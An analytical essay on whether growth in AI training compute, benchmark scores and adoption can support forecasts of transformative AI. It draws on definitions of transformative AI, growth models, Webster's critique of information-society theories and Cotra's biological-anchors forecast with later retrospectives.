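# Can Trends in Compute, Benchmarks and Adoption Justify Forecasts of Transformative AI?

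## What the forecasts claim and what the argument needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term spread after 2016 among researchers and funders who wanted a name for very powerful AI that applied whether or not it resembled the human mind. Forecasters have since predicted when it will arrive. Many start from quantities that are fairly easy to count, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, the systems' test scores, and the number of people and firms that use them. All of these have risen steeply. Concluding from these trends that AI will transform society requires several further premises, and forecasters differ a good deal in how openly they state them.

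### What counts as transformative

The comparison with the two revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Because the comparison left much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more concrete definition with three conditions, any one of which would be enough: AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives a comparable transition; AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages; or surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology could become the main driver of such a transition. The second condition concerns ability, so a system could meet it before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky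 thought AI that met the concrete definition would probably meet the rough one too, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* adds that the intended change is extremely large, and may differ from what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

Other definitions use a growth rate instead of a historical comparison. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives gross world product, the total output of the world economy, to grow at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports her definition and uses a similar term, "explosive growth", for growth of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it more precisely,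 requiring real gross world product in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the highest earlier level excludes a quick recovery from a crash.

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a much lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. The research organisation RAND explains total factor productivity growth as the growth that remains after accounting for extra hours of work and extra capital. At 30% a year, the world economy doubles in under three years and grows about fourteenfold in a decade. If total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year, the lower threshold is 3–5%, and output might take a decade or longer to double. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asks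 about AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, rather than about growth.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use the history of technology to distinguish three levels of change from AI. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well resourced. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI is extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky and most forecasters call this third level simply "transformative". Showing that AI is coming to have effects like electricity's would therefore be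 important, but it would not show that AI will bring the change whose date they forecast.

These definitions fit different events. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose main expectation is that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". That would be at least as deep a transition as any in history, but it would not meet any growth test. A permanent surveillance state might also meet Karnofsky's definition with ordinary growth. The Industrial Revolution would fail a 30% test too. In the data that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% only shortly after 1900. The 30% threshold repeats that tenfold increase.

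Forecast dates also depend on definitions. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. That reading is generous to the respondents, since the survey asked when machines could do every occupation, not when employers would use them. The wording probably explains at least part of the 69-year gap.

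### The numbers that forecasters use

Indicators of AI progress fall into three families, of which compute is the most regular. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Many forecasters multiply this growth by gains from better algorithms to get the growth in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues estimate at about tenfold a year.

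Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In one recent scheme, a score of 100% means matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Sarma and colleagues cite scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, released in 2025, under this scheme. A related measure tracks the length of the tasks a system can complete.

Adoption figures count users, firms or revenue. The standard example is the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Such a count gives an adoption rate, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. It does not measure how much they use it or what it changes for them.

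### From inputs to a changed society

An argument that growth in compute will transform society must link compute to capability, capability to useful work, useful work to economic effects, and those effects to a transformed society. Each link depends on a bridging assumption, a premise that the trend itself does not establish.

Forecasting capability from compute requires assuming that more computation will keep improving the abilities that matter, and not just scores on today's tests. Genewein and colleagues regard compute as the tractable part of the forecast and its translation into capability as the hard part. Scaling laws, curves that relate a model's performance to the resources devoted to it, have predicted well over limited ranges, though researchers have also found cases where the simple versions fail. The forecast also depends heavily on how much capability each increase in compute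 adds. If every equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute, exponential growth in compute yields only linear progress, whereas if capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially as well.

This assumption has held up well recently. Genewein and colleagues' examples of work by current systems include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. More of the doubt is now about the later steps.

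Anyone who infers useful work from capability has to assume that a system will do in a workplace what it does in a test, reliably and at a price someone will pay, and that organisations will then adopt it. The first assumption depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the top systems bunched near the maximum score, and that test questions have leaked into training data. They also treat the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation as three different things to forecast, with possible delays between them. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They add that AI could move faster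 because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and capable systems might help with their own deployment.

Price looks like the smaller obstacle. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

The step from work to economic effect depends on how completely AI can stand in for labour. Erdil and Besiroglu show why with a simple growth model. Output is

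Y = A·K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including the ones that do what workers used to do. Some output goes into building more machines and some into research, which raises A. Research gets harder as technology advances, and a ratio λ/φ captures this: in the long run, 1% more research effort gives about λ/φ% more technology. Growth speeds up without limit, in the model, whenever

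λ/φ + β > 1

An estimate for the American economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so any β above 0.68 is enough. If machines can do all the work, β should be near 1, comfortably above that threshold, because a second copy of every factory and every AI worker would roughly double output. But if production still needs human workers, their number does not rise with output. Elsewhere in the same paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour a weight of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital. The sum of λ/φ and β is then 0.62, short of the required 1, and growth does not accelerate. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that machines can broadly substitute for human workers, and the growth arithmetic is no evidence for that premise.

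Even with substitution, scarce inputs could hold output back. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation however much machine intelligence were available. Erdil and Besiroglu add land and energy to the possible constraints. They think many objections of this type lack numbers, but they still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only "about even". The published growth scenarios collected in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* range from 0.12% to 30% a year.

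The last step, from economic effect to a changed society, assumes that growth brings a lasting change in how people live, work and hold power. The sociologist Frank Webster has objected to earlier theories of the "information society" on the grounds that more of something does not by itself make a new kind of society. This objection matters less the larger the economic effect is. A rise in growth from 3% to 4% could easily leave institutions as they were, but it is hard to imagine a fourteenfold rise in world output within ten years doing so.

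### Forecast, transformation, diagnosis

Forecasters use rising numbers to support three different claims. An indicator forecast is only the claim that a number will keep rising. It requires consistent measurement, a reasonably long data series and some reason to think the causes of the growth will persist. The causes are fairly clear for compute. Genewein and colleagues attribute its growth to hardware that gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and to spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of about fourfold, which over ten years means a 58-fold increase instead of a millionfold one. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, argues that physical or economic limits must eventually end such trends, and that the useful question is when they will do so.

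An indicator forecast can also prove too cautious without showing much about society. CeSIA describes how skilled forecasters expected AI systems to score 57% by June 2022 on a benchmark its chapter calls MATH, though the figures are those for MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Systems reached 68%, a result the forecasters had thought extremely unlikely, and GPT-4 soon scored 86.4%. The test could not show how much useful work or economic growth should follow from the extra eleven points in the 2022 result.

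A transformation forecast is a prediction that society will change fundamentally, usually by some date. It holds only if every bridging assumption it relies on comes true in time. The best-known early example barely used trends. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036), while writing that extrapolation offered "little to go on". He relied mainly on long discussions with a few AI researchers about which technical problems remained.

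A diagnosis is a claim that the change in kind is already under way. Supporting it requires present evidence that AI is causing an effect on society large enough to count as such a change. People made diagnoses before the current systems existed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a White House statement from 2018 that AI "is quickly transforming American life", and they judge that the effects people had in mind fell far short of an industrial revolution.

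Productivity growth in the United States has picked up recently, but it is hard to tell whether AI is the cause. In a paper for the think tank EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson observes that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that its start coincided with a burst of job-changing and business formation during the pandemic. AI may be contributing by now, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Syverson considers a sustained rise from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Even if AI had caused all of it, growth would be about one and a half times its old rate, well short of three to five times. Official statistics could be missing part of the effect, since, as Agrawal and colleagues note, GDP leaves out free digital goods and many improvements in quality. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that AI has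 not transformed growth, but it isn't evidence that AI has.

### The heated water

Karnofsky later defended the use of trends with the analogy of a pot of water that has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit and will boil at 212°. Someone watching only for bubbles would see no trend. He made the same point about January 2020, when hospitals were still quiet but the growth in COVID-19 cases already allowed some people to foresee the emergency.

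This argument works as a reply to people who dismiss transformative AI because nothing looks transformed yet. To support a date, however, it requires knowing where the threshold is and what happens there. The cook knows from experience that water boils at 212°F. In the epidemic, doctors could estimate how many beds there were and what share of patients would need one.

Forecasters have proposed several thresholds for transformative AI, including matching the computation of a human brain, completing tasks that take people weeks or months, and doing half of all paid work. Scaling laws and growth models are the candidates for a law connecting current trends to these thresholds. But scaling laws only relate compute to test performance, and growth models apply only once machines can replace workers, so neither covers the step from test performance to replacing workers. Nobody has observed an economy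 cross any of these thresholds. Forecasters also haven't settled which measure best shows how close AI is to a threshold, since compute, test scores and task length can rise at different speeds.

The kettle analogy also gives some reason for caution about timing. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the threshold for AI might similarly depend on conditions such as regulation or energy supply. Water that has reached 212°F also doesn't turn to steam at once, because boiling it all away takes several times as much heat as bringing it up from room temperature.

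### Multiplying the links

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four steps, from compute to capability, to useful work, to economic effect and to a changed society, a 75% chance of holding by some date. Every step looks like a good bet. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32

and the transformation is more likely not to happen by then. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general, and it is why confidence in each part of a story does not add up to confidence in the story.

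The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because the steps have causes in common. Imagine an even chance that AI turns out to be very general and adaptable. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of holding; if it does not, 55%. Averaged over the two cases, every step still has its 75%. But the chance that all four hold is now

½ × 0.95⁴ + ½ × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.45

Forecasters can avoid the error by asking how probable each step is given that the earlier ones have held, but people find this hard to do when they estimate the steps one at a time.

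AI might also transform the world without first taking over most jobs. Karnofsky emphasized this possibility, giving a breakthrough in a single science and surveillance as examples. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the transformation does not go through the economy at all. If such routes together had an independent 10% chance, they would raise the 45% to about 51%.

Correlation can also lower the figure. Very rapid gains in capability might frighten governments into restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth, though they doubt that governments could sustain the global coordination required. A forecaster who expects rapid gains to prompt restrictions should give an estimate below 32%.

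## The claim that more information made a new society

From the 1960s to the 1980s, some economists and sociologists concluded that the rich countries were leaving industrial society behind and becoming "information societies". Most cited statistics showing that a large and rising share of output and jobs involved handling information instead of growing or making things. Their conclusion was a diagnosis in the sense used above, and Frank Webster objected to it. His objection also applies to AI, though some parts of it are more convincing than others.

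### How Machlup, Porat and Bell counted

According to Jonscher's *Information resources and economic productivity*, the Princeton economist Fritz Machlup was the first to measure how much of an economy goes into creating and processing knowledge. Machlup's *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962) estimated American spending on knowledge at $136.4 billion for 1958, almost 29% of gross national product (GNP). Education made up 44% of this, and communication media, from books to telephones, made up 28%. The rest was information services such as law, medicine and insurance (13%), research and development (8%), and information machines, including computers (6.5%).

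The total is so large because Machlup defined knowledge broadly. He counted anyone who creates "a state of knowing in anybody's mind" as a producer of knowledge, which includes a teacher explaining long division as well as a mathematician proving a theorem. He also counted religious instruction and comic books.

Machlup also adjusted GNP to match his total. Official statistics leave out the wages that students give up by staying in education, so he added $20.7 billion for these to both figures. Without them, the ratio falls from 29% to about 25%. Another $27.2 billion of his total was intermediate product, such as office supplies and legal advice, which firms use up in making something else. GNP excludes intermediate product to avoid counting it twice, so the 29% is not strictly a share of GNP. Final products alone come to about 23%. Either change lowers the result by at least three percentage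 points, although Machlup thought that removing doubtful items would barely affect it.

Machlup also counted workers, and found that the share of employed Americans in knowledge-producing jobs rose from 23.6% in 1940 to 31.3% in 1958. He included managers, clerks, most professionals, printers, and sales staff outside retail, on the grounds that nearly all of them earned their living mainly by talking and writing.

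Porat (1977), a study for the US Department of Commerce titled *The Information Economy*, reached a much higher figure. Godin (2008), a history with the same title, explains the method. Porat used value added, the amount that each producer adds to the value of what it buys in, which avoids double counting. He divided information work into two sectors. The primary sector, industries that sell information goods and services, produced 25.1% of national income in 1967, up from around 18% in 1929. The secondary sector was information work inside organisations that mainly do something else, such as the accounts department of a car maker. Porat estimated its size from workers' occupations and got another 21%. Together the sectors made up 46% of GNP and 53% of labour income. By his count, information workers grew from under 10% of the workforce in 1860 to over 40% in 1970.

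Nearly half of Porat's information economy was therefore work that no customer had bought as information. He concluded that the United States was now an information-based economy, but if he had left that work out, information would have made up about a quarter of the economy. *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy* (Apte and Nath, 2007) later put information's share of the economy at 56% for 1992 and 63% for 1997.

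Governments took up these figures quickly. Porat's report is dated May 1977, and by July the Canadian government had an overview paper, Canadian Economic Services' *Canada and "The Information Economy"* (1977), that drew on his and Machlup's methods of "information accounting". Officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had struggled for years to define information, and Godin thinks Porat's accounting gave them a definition and a field of action. The US National Science Foundation used a narrower definition and found that scientific information and data collection made up only about 1–2% of the federal government's scientific activities. It stopped counting after 1978, partly because the amount was so small.

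The sociologist Daniel Bell made the best-known argument from occupations in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) and later essays. Manufacturing jobs were declining and service jobs were growing, which Bell took as a shift from manual to white-collar work. Since information is the raw material of white-collar work, he concluded that information workers had become the predominant group. By the early 2000s, services employed over 70% of workers in Western Europe, Japan and North America. But service work and information work only partly overlap. A hospital cleaner is a service worker but handles no more information than a machinist does, and manufacturing jobs include payroll clerks at steelworks, who handle information all day.

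### Webster's objections

Webster, in *Theories of the Information Society*, a textbook first published in 1995, sorts definitions of the information society by the kind of evidence their supporters use. Five of them depend on there being more of something:

- Technological definitions count computers, internet connections and similar equipment.
- Economic definitions, such as Porat's, use the share of output that comes from information.
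- Occupational definitions use the share of workers who handle information. Webster puts Bell here.
- Spatial definitions concern the networks that connect distant places. Webster points out that the post and the telegraph did this long ago.
- Cultural definitions start from the growing mass of broadcasts, advertisements and fashions in daily life. Everyone notices it, but hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

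Webster's first complaint is that nobody says how much is enough to make an information society. In 2005 almost 60% of British households could get online, compared with 80% in Denmark. He asks whether an information society is one where everybody has a computer, whether the computer has to be connected to a network, and whether use by organisations matters more than use at home. Porat's figures have the same problem. By 1967 information made up more than half of labour income but not of GNP, and there is no obvious reason for a society to change when information goes from 49% to 51% of output.

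He also objects that the totals combine very different things. A railway signaller has to know the timetable, keep a full record of traffic and communicate with other signallers down the line, and needs little physical strength with modern equipment, yet statisticians class the signaller as a manual worker. Someone who repairs photocopiers may do hot, dirty and heavy work but counts as an information worker. Porat conceded that the distinction between information workers and other workers was one "of degree, not of kind".

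Better sorting would not entirely solve this, because a headcount gives every worker the same weight. A few thousand more telecommunications engineers might change a society more than a much larger number of new social workers, but Porat's method puts both in the same category. Measuring by price has a similar defect. Few people would call *The Sun*, a British tabloid, more informative than the *Financial Times*, but it sold millions of copies when the *Financial Times* sold 400,000.

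Jonscher's *Information Technology and the United States Economy* reported a general conclusion that about half of American economic activity was information processing, but noted that the exact findings varied with the definitions. Such disagreement continued after the 1970s. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2001) attributed the wide range of estimates for the "new economy" of the internet boom to a lack of common definitions.

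Webster mainly objects to inferring a new kind of society from an increase in the quantity of information. There were many more cars in 2006 than in 1970, but nobody announced a "car society". Food is more necessary to life than information and has become far cheaper and more varied, but nobody speaks of a "Food Society". Webster accepts that modern life would be impossible without computers, but he argues that something can be indispensable without defining a social order. In a 2002 chapter, *The Information Society Revisited*, he writes that the case for a new type of society "rests on faulty logic and inadequate evidence". The philosopher John Gray, reviewing Webster's book for Times Higher Education, went further and called the information society a "content-free idea".

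### Theoretical knowledge

Webster is more sympathetic to a definition that does not depend on volume, in which an information society is one where theoretical knowledge has an importance it used to lack. He means knowledge that is abstract, applies beyond the case at hand, and is codified in books or elsewhere. Bell had called the inventors of the Industrial Revolution "talented tinkerers" who were indifferent to science. Webster's examples include George Stephenson's locomotive and James Watt's steam engines, which he describes as practical solutions to practical problems. Genetics and computing, by contrast, start from known principles. He thinks the same is now true of road repair, sewage disposal, and economic policy, where governments use theories about inflation and employment.

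He finds this definition more persuasive because it describes a change in how people use knowledge, which could be decisive even if the amounts involved were small. He imagines a society like those in H. G. Wells's fiction, in which a small elite of experts holds power and most people have no work. Its employment statistics would include few information workers, but knowledge would clearly be the basis of its social order.

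Webster does not claim to prove that this has happened. He thinks the numbers of graduates and scientific journals are poor measures of theoretical knowledge. He also suspects that theoretical knowledge has been growing in importance for as long as modern societies have existed, which makes it hard to say that a new society began in the 1970s.

To establish the claim, a historian could compare a sample of important inventions from 1750–1850 with one from recent decades and ask whether each inventor could have started without published theory. Farming, medicine and government would need similar comparisons. If the answer changed from mostly yes to mostly no within a few decades, the historian could roughly date the change. The historian would still have to show that relying on theory had altered who holds power or how people make decisions, since a society could use much more theory and otherwise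 stay the same.

Anyone doing a study like this would have to count many inventions and decide what proportion was enough, so Webster's preferred definition is open to his own complaint about thresholds. But the definition gives a better reason to think that what is counted matters.

### The replies

One reply is that historians treat the movement of workers from farms to factories as evidence that Britain had industrialised, although nobody set a required percentage in advance. If the lack of a threshold ruled out an information society, it would also rule out an industrial one.

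I think this reply succeeds against the complaint about thresholds, but the two cases are not fully alike.

People who took factory jobs usually also began to work for wages, keep fixed hours and live in towns. The number of factory workers therefore tracks a change in how people lived, which historians can describe without using that number. But a typist who leaves a steelworks for an insurance company moves from industry to services in the statistics, even though her way of life may hardly change.

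A threshold can also be vague and still have clear cases on either side. No single lost hair makes a man bald, yet some men plainly are. So theorists of the information society don't need to give an exact number for where it begins. But they disagree about whether to look at computers, output or jobs, whereas people agree that baldness depends on hair.

The Hungarian historian Laszlo Karvalics argues in *How to defend the original, multi-criteria theories of Information Society?* (2010) that Webster attacked a position nobody held. Karvalics says the original theories combined many criteria and described a change of civilisation, in which the amount of information was only one element. He thinks Webster split these theories into single indicators and so played down a real change of paradigm. In his reading, Bell never relied on occupations alone, and Machlup was not a theorist of the information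 society.

Karvalics has a point about Machlup, who drew conclusions about school reform and the job prospects of unskilled workers, not about a new civilisation. But he goes too far in saying that nobody in the literature ever claimed that more information results in a radically new society. Porat came close when he called the United States an information society because information made up almost half of its GNP. Porat could answer that he was only defining an "information society" as one where information is the main economic activity. His statement would then be true by definition, and nothing would follow from it about politics, class or daily life.

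Several criteria would be better evidence than one if they were independent, but these overlap. Porat calculated his secondary sector from occupational data, so his share of output and Bell's share of jobs partly reflect the same office workers. Karvalics leaves his comparison of the multi-criteria theories to a later paper, so he does not settle in his reply which combination of changes would be enough.

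### Counts as evidence

Webster's argument shows that counts of information activity cannot define a new society on their own, because a high count is neither sufficient nor necessary for one. A country could spend most of its income on information while power and daily life stayed much the same, as in his example of a nation of couch potatoes who watch images day and night. If a few experts ran a society, the count would be low but the change would be large.

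His comparison with food is less convincing. The absence of a "Food Society" only shows how people choose names. More productive farming let most people stop growing food, and without that there would have been far fewer factory workers. So a large enough change in the food supply did help create a new kind of society, which people named after industry.

Nor does it follow that counts are no evidence. A fever does not define an infection, but doctors still take temperatures. The value of a count depends on how likely it would have been to rise anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that society has changed in kind. Suppose also that the observed growth in office work had a 90% chance of occurring if society had changed, and a 60% chance if it had not, because firms hire clerks for many reasons. The probability of a change in kind then becomes

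(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

which is only a small increase. If the indicator had just a 10% chance of rising without such a change, the same calculation would give about 0.69. These numbers are invented, but they show why a count of AI users, for example, is weak evidence if people would try a chatbot whether or not it changed their lives.

Machlup's tables also show knowledge producers' share of pay, which is probably more informative than their share of employment. If knowledge were becoming the main source of wealth and power, their share of pay should rise. Between 1940 and 1950 their share of employment rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, but their income stayed at 29.0% of all employees' pay. Machlup attributed most of this to clerical work, where the number of women had grown by almost 80% and pay was lower than in the other knowledge-producing jobs he counted. By 1958 the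 income share had reached 32.4%, and professional and technical workers had gained the most. The employment share rose by about four percentage points in each period, but only the second period gives much support to the idea that knowledge was becoming more important.

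## Biological anchors: a date from computing power

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when some company or government could afford it. Her median date was near 2050. Six years of data now allow a partial check of this forecast.

Earlier forecasts had also compared computers with brains. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match the brain's processing power. Computers reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with the same title as the expert survey mentioned earlier, Cotra explains that such forecasts estimated the computing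 power needed to run a brain-like program but left out the computing power needed to find one. In modern AI, that search is training, which takes far more computing power than running the finished system once.

### How much computation training would take

Cotra began by estimating how much computation the human brain performs. Computer scientists count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who made this estimate, thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. Cotra raised the central figure to 10¹⁶ for an AI system, mainly because human designs, such as cameras, tend to be less efficient than their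 evolved counterparts, such as eyes.

Existing neural networks suggest that a system running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the computation per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so that ten times as many parameters need about six times as many examples. For this system that means some 10¹³ examples.

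H is the "effective horizon", or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. It may be one second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, up to about 12 days, and up to 32 years. Multiplying the middle values gives 10²⁹ × H. Her results centre nearer 10³⁰ × H, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single numbers.

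Her other anchors take different quantities from biology:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, since AI systems need far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 had read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.
- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. This anchor treats each byte as a parameter and assumes a horizon of years, because evolution had to wait a generation to test each change.
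- **Evolution.** Some 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

*Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide by the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, gives the medians below. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the route needing the least computing power, among those that would work with 2020 methods.

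| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements, though Cotra constrained them with one piece of evidence. The most expensive published training run at the time, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a few thousand times that amount were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore lowered the probability of low compute requirements, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

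The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the resources grow exponentially, so a threshold ten times higher delays the date by only a few years. The date therefore depends as much on the growth rates as on the biology.

### When someone could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Her forecast limited how far the price could fall and how much algorithms could improve.

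A rounded example for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. In 2025, $1 billion at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4×10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is 3×10³⁴ with 2020 algorithms, or about 7.5×10³³ after five years of improvement. That leaves a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude. Spending grows 1.41-fold a year, hardware 1.32-fold, and algorithms 1.32-fold if they halve the requirement every 2.5 years. Together,

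1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

which closes 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. The gap takes about 19 years to close, so someone could afford this system in about 2044.

Cotra averaged over all the anchors and got a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The probability rises more slowly after mid-century partly because spending reaches its ceiling. At 3% economic growth this happens in the early 2040s, and the combined growth rate then falls from about 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

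### What happened to the inputs

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions about the growth of effective compute with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra was fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about threefold.

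Cotra's figure came mostly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander cites later research in which efficiency improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the study would have implied that efficiency grew only about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she described her estimates in general as "very much in flux".

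The effect on dates is easy to illustrate. Crossing 12 orders of magnitude at a growth factor of g per year takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years

At 3.6-fold annual growth, the rate Alexander says Cotra and her successors expected, this takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, the rate he takes from Epoch AI, it takes about 12. The expected rate may have been even lower. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which revises a later model, puts it at about 2.5-fold, which agrees with the example above and would mean 30 years. Changing only the algorithmic trend in that example, from 1.32-fold to threefold a year since 2020, moves the date from 2044 to about 2032. This requires slightly more algorithmic progress than Cotra's ceiling allowed.

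Genewein and colleagues' 2026 estimates of overall growth rates are still close to those Alexander uses. But training compute hasn't risen with every new system. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, but only about 5×10²⁵ for GPT-5. Developers had found that they could also improve results with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and by letting a system reason for longer before it answers, which doesn't count toward training compute.

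If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4.5, they would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Threefold annual gains in algorithms since 2020 would make that equivalent to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP in Cotra's terms. The weakest part of this extrapolation is the algorithmic multiplier of about 1,000, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips. On these figures, AI has passed the median of the lifetime anchor without the economic growth that Cotra's definition requires. It is short of the short-horizon anchor by a factor of about 100 and of the medium-horizon anchor by a factor of about 30,000. At tenfold growth a year, those gaps would close around the end of 2028 and in 2031.

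### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. It starts from an assumed training requirement, originally 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and has AI taking over tasks gradually. Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% would take two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that reaching 100% would take four more. He also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

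Alexander then cites John Crox's 2025 report card on the model. Using Epoch AI's growth figures, it brings the date to 2030, which Alexander thinks is about where current opinion lies. He concludes that correcting one or two inputs would have made Cotra's forecast look prescient.

The figures in *Takeoff speeds update* suggest that this is too generous, because only roughly half of the shift in its date comes from corrected data. The rest comes from a new judgement about how close AI already was, namely an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The original date is 2040, and new growth rates alone move it to late 2034. The 2.5% estimate lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP, which alone moves the date to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, and a set of scenarios that allow for slower growth has a mean of 2030.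 Evidence for the 2.5% is thin. The paper gives a plausible range of 1–10%, based on tests of software and research tasks and on interviews with researchers.

The retrospective vindicates Cotra's choice of variables. Investment in computing rose about as she expected, and more effective compute kept producing better systems. Both are successes for a forecast based on indicators, and many people in 2020 would not have expected them.

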